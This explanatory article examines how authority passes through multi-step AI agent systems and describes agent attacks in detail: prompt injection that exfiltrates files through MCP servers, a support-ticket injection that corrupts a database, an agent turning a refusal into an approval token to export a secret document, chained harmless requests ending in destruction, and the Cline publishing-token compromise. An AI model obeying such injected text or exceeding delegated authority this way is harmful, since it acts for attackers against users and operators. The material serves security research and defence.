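# Authority, trust and privilege in multi-step AI agent systems

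## How one request becomes a chain of agent actions

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools, together with the software that runs it. A single request, such as sorting an inbox, fixing a program or preparing a payment run, can set off dozens of actions across several programs, some of which are agents themselves. Each action uses somebody's rights, such as a login to a mailbox, a key to a database or a company's access to its bank. Researchers study how these rights pass along the chain and how an attacker can come to use them even though each step looks permitted. Much of their vocabulary comes from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s.

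### Agents, tools and the software around them

A language model without tools only produces text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry them out, as Granados describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as searching the mail, reading a file or sending a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for human users "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In its example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, saved to a file. The agent searches the mail, retrieves messages and writes to the disk, and the result of each call shapes the next one.

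The model emits a structured request for each action rather than running it itself, and the surrounding software, called the harness, handles the request. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the parts of a harness as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. The programming interface to Anthropic's Claude models keeps no memory between calls, so at each turn the harness has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions, all past actions and any new material. The user's request and a stranger's email therefore reach the model in the same block of text.

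The design of the tools also affects how much the harness can determine about an action before running it. An agent that works through a general command line gives the harness a string of characters, in the same format whether the command is harmless or destructive. A dedicated payment tool would give it a recipient and an amount, so it could check them or hold the payment until the user confirms.

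Bigger tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator receives the task, splits it up and hands parts to sub-agents, each of which starts with its own fresh context. Anthropic found that letting Claude Opus 4.6 create sub-agents raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. But a sub-agent receives only as much of the user's original request as the orchestrator passes on.

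Most of these connections now use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers used to write a custom connection for each new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents MCP as a single replacement for those connections, and the MCP project compares it to a USB-C port. The protocol defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user works with. It creates clients, and each client talks to exactly one server, which offers tools or data. The part of the MCP specification that defines these roles, *Architecture* (2026), makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. Servers receive only the context they need, and the full conversation stays with the host. This helps protect privacy, since a calendar server doesn't need to read the user's bank mail, but it also means that a server asked to make a payment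 cannot check the conversation to see what led to the request.

The standard has spread fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's developer kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

### Five layers of principals

With so many programs between a request and its effect, it helps to have a fixed list of the parties. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, supply one. They call each party a principal, a term that Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined in 1975 as the entity that receives authorizations and is thus the unit of accountability. The review arranges principals in five layers, counted from zero:

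- Layer 0 is the user, the person whose request starts the work or whose data it touches. All legitimate authority starts here.
- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools, supplies its credentials and sets its policies. An operator may forbid what a user asks for. It may also expose tools that a particular user has no right to use.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, which interprets the task and decides what to call.
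- Layer 3 holds the sub-agents, which may bring their own memories, hidden prompts and credentials.
- Layer 4 holds the tool endpoints: the databases, file systems, mailboxes and payment services where something finally happens.

The layers show the order of authority, not how agents are connected. Real systems branch and merge, and agents also pass work to their peers. In a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes down the layers, a rule called attenuation.

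Layer 4 is awkward because an inbox is both an object that the agent has a right to read and an interface (a channel by which content enters the agent) that anyone with the address can write to. Text that arrives through the inbox may change how the agent uses its authority.

### The invoice example

Surapani and colleagues trace one hypothetical failure through all five layers. The case is simple enough that readers can ask at every step who is acting, for whom, and with whose rights.

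1. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The user acts for themselves and lends the orchestrator their right to read the mail. The request mentions no payment.
2. The orchestrator reads the messages, and one of them contains hostile text. The orchestrator acts for the user, with the user's right to read, and does exactly what the user wanted.
3. The text asks for something more, such as forwarding data or paying a bill. The one acting here is the sender, for the sender's own benefit. The sender holds no rights in the system at all, only the ability that every stranger has to put a message in an inbox.
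4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent and leaves out the limit to reading. On paper it still acts for the user. In effect it now works for the sender.
5. The sub-agent calls a payment tool, which receives a valid credential and carries out the request. The sub-agent acts for the orchestrator, and so, as far as its own context shows, for the user. The right to pay came with the credential and was never part of the user's request.
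6. The service at the end of the chain confirms who is calling. It cannot tell that an email led the orchestrator beyond what the user had delegated and the operator had allowed.

The actor at each step is easy to identify, but the party it acts for changes between the third and fourth steps, and no component records the change.

The missing read-only limit is the obvious fault, and restoring it would have stopped this payment. But the orchestrator had already accepted a request from a message it was only supposed to read. That fault would still cause harm when a user asks the assistant to summarise the invoices and pay the ones that are due, because that task can't be read-only.

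### Authentication and authorization

In the sixth step, the payment service performs authentication. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to something. They picture a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door who lets a visitor in if something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. In the invoice case, the credential matched, so the payment service did the guard's job correctly, but the money still went to the wrong person.

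Surapani and colleagues use "authorization" a little differently. For them it is the decision whether policy, scope, delegation or consent allows a requested action, and they want a system to take that decision afresh at every tool call. The 1975 definition describes a grant that somebody makes in advance. The gap between the two is where the invoice payment falls. The finance sub-agent had a working grant of access to the payment tool, and nobody had decided that this payment should go out. (A related distinction, between a permission that a mechanism will honour and the authority an agent really has, needs more room than a definition.)

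### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when somebody who lacks its legitimate rights leads it into using them. The name comes from a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells this "nearly true story", which is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

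Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in the system directory and gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had the licence, and the compiler wrote its output over the billing records.

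Hardy finds no one clearly at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Banning output to the system directory would have blocked people with a proper reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the licence, and had "no way to keep them apart". The engineers then added a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but they soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. With capabilities, a user who wants debugging output has to supply their own right to write to the file along with its name.

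In the invoice case, the orchestrator and its finance sub-agent are in the same position as the compiler. The user has given them the right to read and the operator has given them the right to pay, and the hostile email misdirects them as the file name misdirected the compiler. Surapani and colleagues list three changes since then. A compiler follows fixed code, while an agent's decision depends on wording and partly on chance. Authority is now spread across people, operators, agents and services. The hostile request arrives as ordinary content in a document or an email. The agent is also in a worse position because the sender of an invoice needs only an email address, while the person who misdirected the compiler was at least a user of the machine.

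### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection mechanisms, as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two of them recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from an accident or an error. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

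Hardy's story shows the limits of both mediation and least privilege. The operating system checked the compiler's access to the billing file and allowed it, so mediation alone did not protect the file. Least privilege would have protected the billing records by limiting the compiler's write access to the statistics file. But a user could still have sent debugging output to the statistics file, and Hardy warns anyone looking for another solution to remember that file.

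A finance sub-agent that has no permission to pay invoices during a summary task cannot pay them, whatever an email says. This is the strongest argument for least privilege in agents. Complete mediation is harder to apply because it is unclear what counts as the source of a request. The sub-agent made the call, the orchestrator asked for it, and a stranger wrote the email that prompted it. If the sub-agent does have permission to pay, a check that examines only the sub-agent will approve the payment.

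### Prompt injection

The orchestrator acted on the email because of prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as planting instructions in outside material, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to do something its user never requested. It works because the model receives both commands and reading material as text and has to judge which is which. Early attacks were blunt orders on a web page, but the effective ones now look like social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, written as a colleague's friendly follow-up about a restructuring, that succeeded in half of the test runs against ChatGPT. That December, the company wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", Fortune (2025) reported. Models have become much more resistant since. According to The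 Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. In a broader test, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. Such a rate is tolerable when the worst outcome is a bad summary, but Surapani and colleagues argue that it is too high for payments, because an attacker can try again.

A developer also cannot solve the problem by having the agent ignore every instruction it comes across, because tool documentation is an outside instruction that the agent must follow to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and summarises both. Most users would be pleased with this. The researchers distinguish it from an attack by where the new input came from and how far it changes the task.

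### Two open questions

Suppose a tester examines each part of the invoice system separately. The mail tool returns the correct messages, the finance sub-agent makes payments when the orchestrator requests them, as intended, and the payment service rejects calls without a valid credential. Every part passes, but the system as a whole still pays the attacker. This raises the question of what a test must cover to find the failure. A second question is what "authorized" means when the payment service accepts the call. It could mean that the credential is valid, that the operator gave the finance sub-agent the right to make payments, or that the user wanted this bill paid.

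## Attacks in which every step looks permitted

The invoice payment is hypothetical, but researchers have produced the same kind of failure in working systems, and it is probably how the makers of a popular coding tool lost control of a release in February 2026. The attacks differ in where the hostile request came from and what it achieved, but in all of them, an engineer who inspected any one component would have found it doing more or less what its owners had set it up to do.

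### A web page, a private file and an outgoing request

Researchers at the security company Snyk wanted to know whether attackers could exploit flaws in MCP servers. They built an agent on LibreChat, an open-source chat platform, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model (*Prompt Injection Meets MCP*, 2025). They gave it two servers: Anthropic's Fetch, which retrieves web pages, and markdownify, a community project that converts web pages or local files into Markdown, a simple text format.

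The user told the agent to fetch a web page, which belonged to an attacker and contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them. It used markdownify to convert a private file on the machine, then used the Fetch server to send the file's contents in a request to an address the attacker controlled. The software never asked the user to confirm these steps, and the hidden instructions also specified a reply that left those steps out.

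The Fetch server's log would show two requests for web addresses, which is all that server is for. The log of markdownify would show one file conversion. The host would have a record of three calls to tools that its owner had installed. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, point out that no message in the chain was malformed, and they attribute the leak to four controls that failed together:

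- Text from an untrusted page entered the model's context and could steer what the agent did next.
- The agent could combine the powers of both servers, web access and file access, within one task.
- The user's consent to fetching a page was not separate from consent to reading a local file and sending it out.
- The logs recorded each action by itself, so the harm showed only when someone put the actions in order.

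Fixing any of the first three could have stopped the leak. A better log would only have revealed it afterwards, unless someone was monitoring the log at the time.

Another of Snyk's demonstrations suggests that consent is the weakest of these. Hidden text in a project file led the model in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to add something extra to a routine cloud command. Cursor asked the developer for approval, but the command it displayed began as the developer would have expected, and Snyk thinks most people would click yes without thinking.

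Zheng and colleagues use the case to show what happens when an agent combines "two correctly functioning servers", though markdownify had security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-5273 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the server would read any file on its machine if a crafted prompt asked for it. It also fetched any web address without filtering, so it could both read a private file and make the outgoing request. Snyk reported these flaws in May 2025, and the maintainer accepted its fixes the next day. Confining the server to one project folder would have protected the private file in the demonstration, but not the files in the project folder, which the agent has good reason to read and which could be sent out the same way. Hardening a server therefore reduces what an attacker can take but leaves open the path from the web page to the outgoing request.

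It is also unclear whose job it was to close that path. The Fetch server's maintainers are responsible for web access, and markdownify's maintainers for file conversion. The host's developers decide how the agent selects tools, and the designers of the user interface may be responsible for consent. Zheng and colleagues found that none of them was responsible for the relevant rule, that material from the web must not lead to reading a local file and sending it out. The MCP specification makes the host responsible for security policy in general, but the researchers found no clause in it that states this rule. They found 30 more failures of this kind by model checking combinations of agent protocols. Such failures are also awkward to report, because whoever receives the report can reply that their own component behaved as intended.

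The pattern doesn't need two servers. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes an agent that reads customers' support tickets and assigns each a priority, with the right to update the company's database. One ticket contained instructions. The agent made every customer's email address unreadable, which broke logins and password resets, and then set the ticket's priority as usual. TrendAI went through the defences that a company might have in place:

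- A web application firewall, which filters incoming traffic, had only ordinary prose to examine.
- The sandbox around the agent passed the tool calls because the agent was allowed to make them.
- Role-based access control, which grants rights according to a user's job, found the agent's account writing to a table that it had permission to change.

The audit log would then show the agent's account, not the attacker. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that older defences fail. Another of its demonstrations relied on a known bug in a supposedly read-only database server, but the support-ticket attack needed no such bug because the agent had write access by design.

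### A refusal that leads to an approval

None of these systems refused the attacker anything, but *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) studies an agent that was refused and got past the refusal by following the office procedure.

Shi and Mou took part in a competition in which teams attack an agent inside a simulated company, where it can use a document service and an approval service. An attacker writes the agent's task and may add a "skill", a short file of extra instructions, but can't alter the model, the services or the record of the run. Shi and Mou used the same method for three attacks: exporting a top-secret document that belongs to the chief executive, reading that document, and reading a confidential workforce plan.

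1. The agent requests the document. The document service finds that the requester has no right to it and refuses, correctly. The refusal message points to a field in which the agent could supply an authorization.
2. The agent asks the approval service for access, with a named approver and a business reason. The request is in good order, so the service issues a token.
3. The agent repeats its request with the token in the field. The document service finds a genuine token and carries out the operation.

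The instructions also looked harmless. The competition scanned each skill and evaluated each task for security, and Shi and Mou's texts passed both checks for all three targets. They read like routine administrative work and contained no order to ignore a policy or impersonate anyone.

To say what went wrong, Shi and Mou write a document operation as D(r, a, α), where r is the document, a is the action and α is the token. They argue that the token should be tied to the whole context in which somebody could properly approve the operation:

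C = (u, p, r, a, d, q)

Here u is the requester, p the approver, r the resource, a the action, d the destination and q the business purpose. Before acting, a safe document service would have to check that the context of the approval matches the operation the agent is now requesting, and that the company's policy allows that combination of person, document, action, recipient and reason. The service in the competition accepted the token as sufficient.

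The token recorded an approver and a broad type of resource. The traces show no enforced link between the token and the requester, the particular document, the action, the destination or the purpose. They also show no check that the approver had authority over the document. A general approval for document access was therefore enough to send the chief executive's document to another address.

Shi and Mou then made 23 further runs. They repeated the original attack nine times. All nine runs reached the token step, and eight completed the target. In the remaining run, the protection had already failed when the agent made a mistake: it used its token on the service's retrieval function but then opened an access log instead of exporting the document. They also tested the attack with one ingredient removed at a time: the skill, the routine business wording, the advice to seek approval, or the instruction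 to stop once the result came back. They ran each variant three times, and all twelve runs succeeded. The other two runs, which didn't involve the document service, never reached the token step.

Even in the runs without the advice to seek approval, the agent got a token, presumably because the refusal message had shown it where a token would go. Most of the blame therefore falls on the services. Shi and Mou accept this, saying that a document service that checked the full context should block the attack even if the agent complied with every instruction. A dishonest employee could probably have taken the same route by hand. But the agent treats the missing approval as one more error to fix to finish the task, and between the refusal and the release, no person considers whether the document should go out.

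This small study covers three document targets in one benchmark, tests no defence, and has too few runs to estimate a success rate. It does show that the failure is repeatable in that benchmark and doesn't depend on one clever phrase.

### Harmless requests in a harmful order

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that leave nothing like an approval token for an engineer to inspect. In its example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive holds a copy. Later, the user says the disk is nearly full and asks the agent to delete all archives, which destroys the document. A rule that judged each call separately would allow the compression, the removal of a duplicate and the routine clean-up. To block the clean-up, it would need to take into account that one of the archives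 held the last copy.

Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC) generates such sequences automatically. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, planned two to six tool calls, of which only the last does harm. It then ran each call in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, worked backwards from the calls and wrote an innocent-sounding user request for each one except the last. Finally, GPT-4.1 had up to three turns to get the agent under test to make the harmful call, and it changed its approach after each reply. It also judged whether the attack had succeeded. The process produced 483 cases in simulated banks, travel agencies, offices and other settings.

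Li and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or 2025. Seven made the harmful call in more than 91% of cases within the three turns. The exception was Magistral Small at 77.8%, which the researchers attributed partly to its limited ability to carry out the tasks. Outright refusals averaged 1.2% by the third turn. These models are now old, so the rates don't necessarily describe current ones.

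The rates also measure only the last step of each attack. The researchers wrote the earlier steps into the conversation as things that had already happened, then tested whether the agent would take the last one. This is a sensible shortcut, since an agent has little reason to refuse to compress a file, but it means that the 91% applies only if all the earlier steps have gone through.

For 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried a single request aimed at the same harmful result, instead of a sequence. It worked 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full method. The sequence therefore helped a good deal, but most of the attacks worked without it. Part of the difference may come from repeated attempts, since GPT-4.1's rate on the full set of cases rose from 87.4% on the first try to 93.4% by the third.

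The best defence in the study also became less effective over repeated attempts. Li and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third. They tested only prompt-based defences, so a program outside the model that tracks what earlier calls have changed might still work.

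It is unclear whether anyone in the archive example exceeds their authority. If the document belongs to the user, the user is entitled to delete it, whether in one request or three. If it belongs to the user's employer, the user might not have that authority. STAC measures whether an agent can be led into harm, such as losing the document, which could happen even if the system enforced everyone's rights perfectly.

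### The Cline release

These attacks all took place in test set-ups, but agents in public use have failed too. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that a coded message on the social network X led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer crypto tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. An incident involving Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations, is better documented because both the company and the researcher who found the weakness have published detailed accounts.

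Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where the public can report bugs by opening "issues". In December 2025 they added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while handling it. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) worked out how a stranger could use this access to get the credentials for publishing Cline.

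| Step | What a check at that point would find |
|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue with instructions in its title | Anyone may open an issue |
| The sorting agent installs and runs outside code | The agent has permission to use the shell |
| The code replaces files in the project's cache, a store of reusable files | Any automated job in the project may write to the cache |
| The nightly release job loads those files | The files match the names that the job expects |
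| The code, now inside the release job, copies the publishing tokens | The release job needs these tokens to do its work |
| Somebody publishes a new version | The token is valid |

The developers had limited the sorting job's permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, but it could not publish anything. Those permissions accurately described what the job could do directly, but they did not cover the shared cache. Separating nightly releases from main ones also gave little protection. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline issue tokens for a publisher rather than a single product, and on npm, a public registry of software packages, both kinds of release use the same package. A token taken from the nightly job could therefore publish the version that everyone installs.

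Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but the staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. A day later, an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan told the company, which replied that it had revoked everything.

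On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline's own program was unchanged, but somebody with the same token could have published something much worse.

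Someone certainly misused the token, and they very likely obtained it through the sorting agent, though this is not proven. Khan reproduced the opening step in a copy of the project, and Cline's nightly releases failed in late January and early February in a way that suggests tampering with the cache. But Khan describes the agent only as the most obvious way in, and Cline's account explains how the route worked without identifying a hostile issue.

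A careful reviewer should have objected to the sorting job even when looking at it alone. Cline concedes that the set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". But the reviewer might well have called the problem minor, because the only valuable secret the job could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. The serious consequence came from the next job, the nightly release, which held the publishing tokens.

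### What went missing between the steps

In each case, a component acted on a request that arrived without some relevant information. The missing information could be the request's origin (who wrote it), purpose (the task for which the user gave the agent access), scope (how far an approval extends) or target (exactly what the action will affect).

| Case | Missing fact | Where it went missing |
|---|---|---|
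| Snyk's two servers | Origin and purpose | Text from the page joined the user's request in the model's context, and the file server received only the name of a file |
| The approval token | Purpose, scope and target | The document service received a token with no enforced link to a reason, an action or a particular document |
| The deleted archive | Target | The last request covered all archives, and nothing marked the one that held the only copy |
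| Cline | Origin, then scope | The release job matched cached files by name and not by who had written them, and a nightly token could also publish main releases |

A remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for another. If a harness had labelled every piece of text with its origin and refused to let web pages or strangers' bug reports trigger new actions, it would have stopped the Snyk leak and the route that Khan found into Cline. It would not have helped with the approval token, because there the hostile instructions were the agent's own task. Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that such remedies have limits. Spotlighting, one defence they tried, marks the user's text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. It lowered the first-attempt success rate against GPT-4.1 only from 87.4% to 85.3%.

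Tying each token to its full context would fix the approval case but would not protect Snyk's agent, which read the file with rights the server already had and never needed an approval. The archive case is harder still, because the missing fact is the state of the disk, which the agent itself had changed two requests earlier. Neither a label on the text nor a better token would supply that fact.

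## What security benchmarks test and what they miss

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well agents resist attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers can run on any agent and score automatically. Most benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 put hostile text in one place and record whether the agent acts on it. Such a test could have caught Cline's sorting agent obeying an issue title, but it would not have covered the shared cache, the nightly release job and the publishing tokens that made the mistake serious.

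### How a benchmark scores an agent

A typical test case has four parts: an ordinary task, a planted attack, a check on whether the attack worked, and a check on whether the agent did the task. Suppose the task is to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The tester adds an email that asks for a payment, then runs the agent in a simulated office with its own mail system and bank. When the agent stops, a program checks the bank's records for the payment and compares the summary with the real invoices.

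Over N runs this gives two numbers. Let k be 1 for a run in which the attack reached its goal and 0 otherwise, and let u be 1 for a run in which the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise. Then:

attack success rate = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / N

utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

An agent's attack success rate means little without its task completion rate, because an agent that does nothing has a perfect attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, measures both. It has 97 tasks and 629 security cases in email, banking, travel and office work, according to Li (2026). *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Li's paper, proposes a similar test for agents on supercomputers.

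Testers can easily misjudge whether an attack succeeded. They can read the agent's final reply, search the log for a forbidden call, have another model judge the log, or inspect the simulated world afterwards. The reply is the least reliable of these. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their reply. A tester who read only the refusal would have recorded a successful defence. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks for effects, such as a changed file, an altered database or a planted secret that reaches the attacker.

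### One channel at a time

The best-known early benchmarks differ mainly in where the tester puts the attack.

| Benchmark | Where the attack sits | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (2024) | A tool's response | The tester writes the response in advance |
| AgentDojo (2024) | Text inside a tool's output | One agent and one request from the user |
| Agent Security Bench, or ASB (2025) | Tool output, stored memory and hidden triggers, among others | No other agent sends messages or takes over part of the task |
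| WASP (2025) | Content on web pages | The agent works through a browser |
| MCPTox (2025) | The descriptions of tools on MCP servers | The user's request is harmless |

These benchmarks showed that agents act on text from strangers. The scores published with them are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

Security benchmarks have gaps even in their coverage of attacks on a single interface. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the entry points for attacks in eight earlier benchmarks. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ASB all test attacks through material that the agent retrieves or receives over a network, but none of them tests attacks through a message from another agent, a job handed to a sub-agent or an MCP service.

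*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that existing evaluations "primarily isolate attacks by their dominant channel". One benchmark covers text in tool output, another covers poisoned memory, and a third covers malicious skills. Each keeps the other channels clean, so a test of hostile web pages starts with a clean memory. None of them tests an attack in which a web page plants a note in the agent's memory that directs a payment the following week.

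Jin and colleagues wrote 155 test cases in which the user's request is harmless but hostile material is spread across a skill and the files around it, such as helper scripts, logs and memory stores. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, in 15.5% of cases. They succeeded in 50.3% of cases against OpenAI's Codex running GLM-5.1, a Chinese model.

To test whether the combination mattered, they also removed the supporting files from 60 of the cases and kept whatever part of the attack the skill's text could express. Success fell sharply where the files were essential to the attack and less where they only delivered or reinforced the message. So a single-channel test would capture only some of these attacks.

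### What ten benchmarks leave unmeasured

Benchmarks also mostly ignore what happens before and after an attack. *Clawed and Dangerous*, a March 2026 review by Chen, Wang and colleagues, checked ten benchmarks against eight things that a company running agents might want to know. The ten were InjecAgent, AgentDojo, ASB, WASP, BIPIA, ToolEmu, AgentDAM, WAInjectBench, SimPrivacy and AgentFuzzer.

| What a benchmark could measure | How many of the ten do |
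|---|---|
| Whether the agent uses tools beyond their declared scope | 0 |
| How long recovery takes after an attack | 0 |
| Whether actions and memory entries carry a verifiable source | 0 |
| Whether a change of plan triggers a new authorization | 0 |
| Whether poisoned memory lasts into later sessions | 1, in part |
| How much the audit log covers | 0 |
| How fast revoking a permission contains the damage | 0 |
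| How well the agent works with safeguards switched on | 3, in part |

Each of the ten benchmarks runs within a single session. ASB partly covers memory because it includes poisoned memory entries, but it reports only whether the attack worked, not whether those entries persisted into a later session.

The Cline incident shows why the missing rows matter. A benchmark would have ended with the removal of the sorting agent, but somebody later used an exposed token that the staff had failed to revoke. A test of revocation would have checked whether that token still worked.

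One weakness of the audit is that the reviewers chose the eight measures themselves, and AgentDojo was not designed to measure recovery. Another is that one person did all the coding, so nobody else checked the partial marks. The zeros are easier to trust, since a single counterexample would disprove any of them. Some zeros were also unavoidable, because nobody can measure whether an agent exceeds its declared scope until developers agree on a format for declaring it.

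### Counting the combinations

If an agent has six interfaces (web pages, email, files, stored memory, tool descriptions and messages from other agents), testing each one alone takes 6 tests. An attack can pass through two different interfaces in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, and through three in 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways. Order matters because a web page that plants a note in memory is a different attack from a note in memory that sends the agent to a web page.

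An agent system with n interfaces has n! / (n − k)! ordered sequences of length k without repeats. With six interfaces, there are 156 sequences of up to three steps, so a tester who has checked each interface separately has covered 6 of them, or just under 4%.

These sequences are possible tests, not failures. Many make no sense in a particular product, and a defence that reliably stops hostile web text removes every sequence that depends on that text. But an attack can use the same interface twice, which adds more sequences.

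Testing combinations of entry points soon requires an impractical number of runs. EvoRiskBench has ten cases for each pairing of nine entry points with five harmful effects, or 450 cases. Covering ordered pairs of entry points equally thoroughly would take 72 × 5 × 10 = 3,600 cases, and ordered triples would take 25,200. Each case has to run on every combination of model and harness under test. Kuang and colleagues tested nine such combinations, which meant 4,050 runs for the single entry points and would mean 32,400 for the pairs. Zhu and colleagues' runs took about 14 minutes each. At that speed, the pairs would take more than 7,500 hours of agent time. Testers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to try.

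### Skills that pass inspection separately

The most direct evidence that combinations of skills matter comes from *CoSA* (Conflict of Skills Attack), published in October 2026 by Zheng, Li and colleagues (a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who analysed the Snyk leak). *CoSA* defines a conflict as a case where skills that each pass a security check lead an agent to break a policy because one skill reuses another's output.

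They first ran a controlled comparison using skills from ClawHub, a public registry. The skills had all passed a scanner that looks for hidden attack logic, undeclared behaviour and openly unsafe content. They wrote 60 requests that named the skills or workflow steps to use, and ran each request twice, once with all the skills the agent needed and once with only one of them. The model, tools, permissions and policy stayed the same. Agents broke the policy in 41 of the 60 runs with several skills and in 5 of the 60 runs with one. The agents completed 55 tasks in each condition.

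One of the requests concerned a job candidate and named a skill that rates how well a candidate fits, another that recommends the next step, and a third that updates the hiring system. The agent treated the recommendation as approval to move the candidate to a final interview, although the system had no valid authorization on record for the change. The rating and the recommendation were only advice, and the update skill did not assess who should advance.

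This case counts as a violation because the task's policy required a separate authorization. However, the user had asked the agent to synchronise the candidate's "resulting" stage in the hiring system, and many people would take that as permission. In a clearer case, the request warned the agent not to assume that relevant material was fit to send to a recipient, but the agent sent a candidate's details to an outside workspace anyway.

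The control condition also has a flaw, because removing the other skills removes the abilities they provide. An agent left with only the rating skill might have had no easy way to update the hiring system, so missing abilities could explain some of the drop from 41 violations to 5. Agents completed 55 tasks in both conditions, which counts against this explanation, but they may not have been the same 55 tasks. The requests also told the agents what to combine, so 41 in 60 is not an estimate of how often agents would run into such conflicts by themselves.

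The larger experiment addresses that last problem. The researchers wrote 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and business before designing any attack, and none of the tasks named a skill. Each of the four simulated departments had 49 to 73 scanned skills from the registry. The attacker could add up to 5% more, or two or three per department. The added skills had to pass the same scanner, and the attacker could not change the existing skills, the model or the permissions.

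CoSA chooses the additions by mapping each existing skill's inputs and outputs. It then looks for a missing business operation that a new skill could supply, or a new connection between existing operations. For example, a new skill could convert internal reports to the format an outside partner's system accepts. This is ordinary office work, but it also opens a path from confidential notes to the partner.

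Five models in three harnesses attempted every task once with the original skills and once with the enlarged set, for 4,320 runs with each set. The share of runs that violated policy rose from 35.02% (1,513) to 58.45% (2,525), with increases in all 15 combinations of model and harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, but it still broke policy in roughly a third of its runs with the enlarged set.

Having more skills to choose from doesn't explain the increase. In the OpenClaw harness, adding the same number of randomly chosen ordinary skills lowered violations from 31.94% to 26.39%. Adding a random pick from CoSA's candidates raised them to 43.40%, and adding CoSA's selection raised them to 54.24%. This ordering makes sense, but the gaps between the figures are approximate because Zheng and colleagues drew each random set only once.

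"Passed inspection" here means only that a scanner passed the new skills, which their makers had designed to cause trouble in combination. A careful person who read them with the department's workflow in mind might have objected to some. The scanner had a mode that checked skills together, but each department's number of severe alerts was the same before and after the new skills were added.

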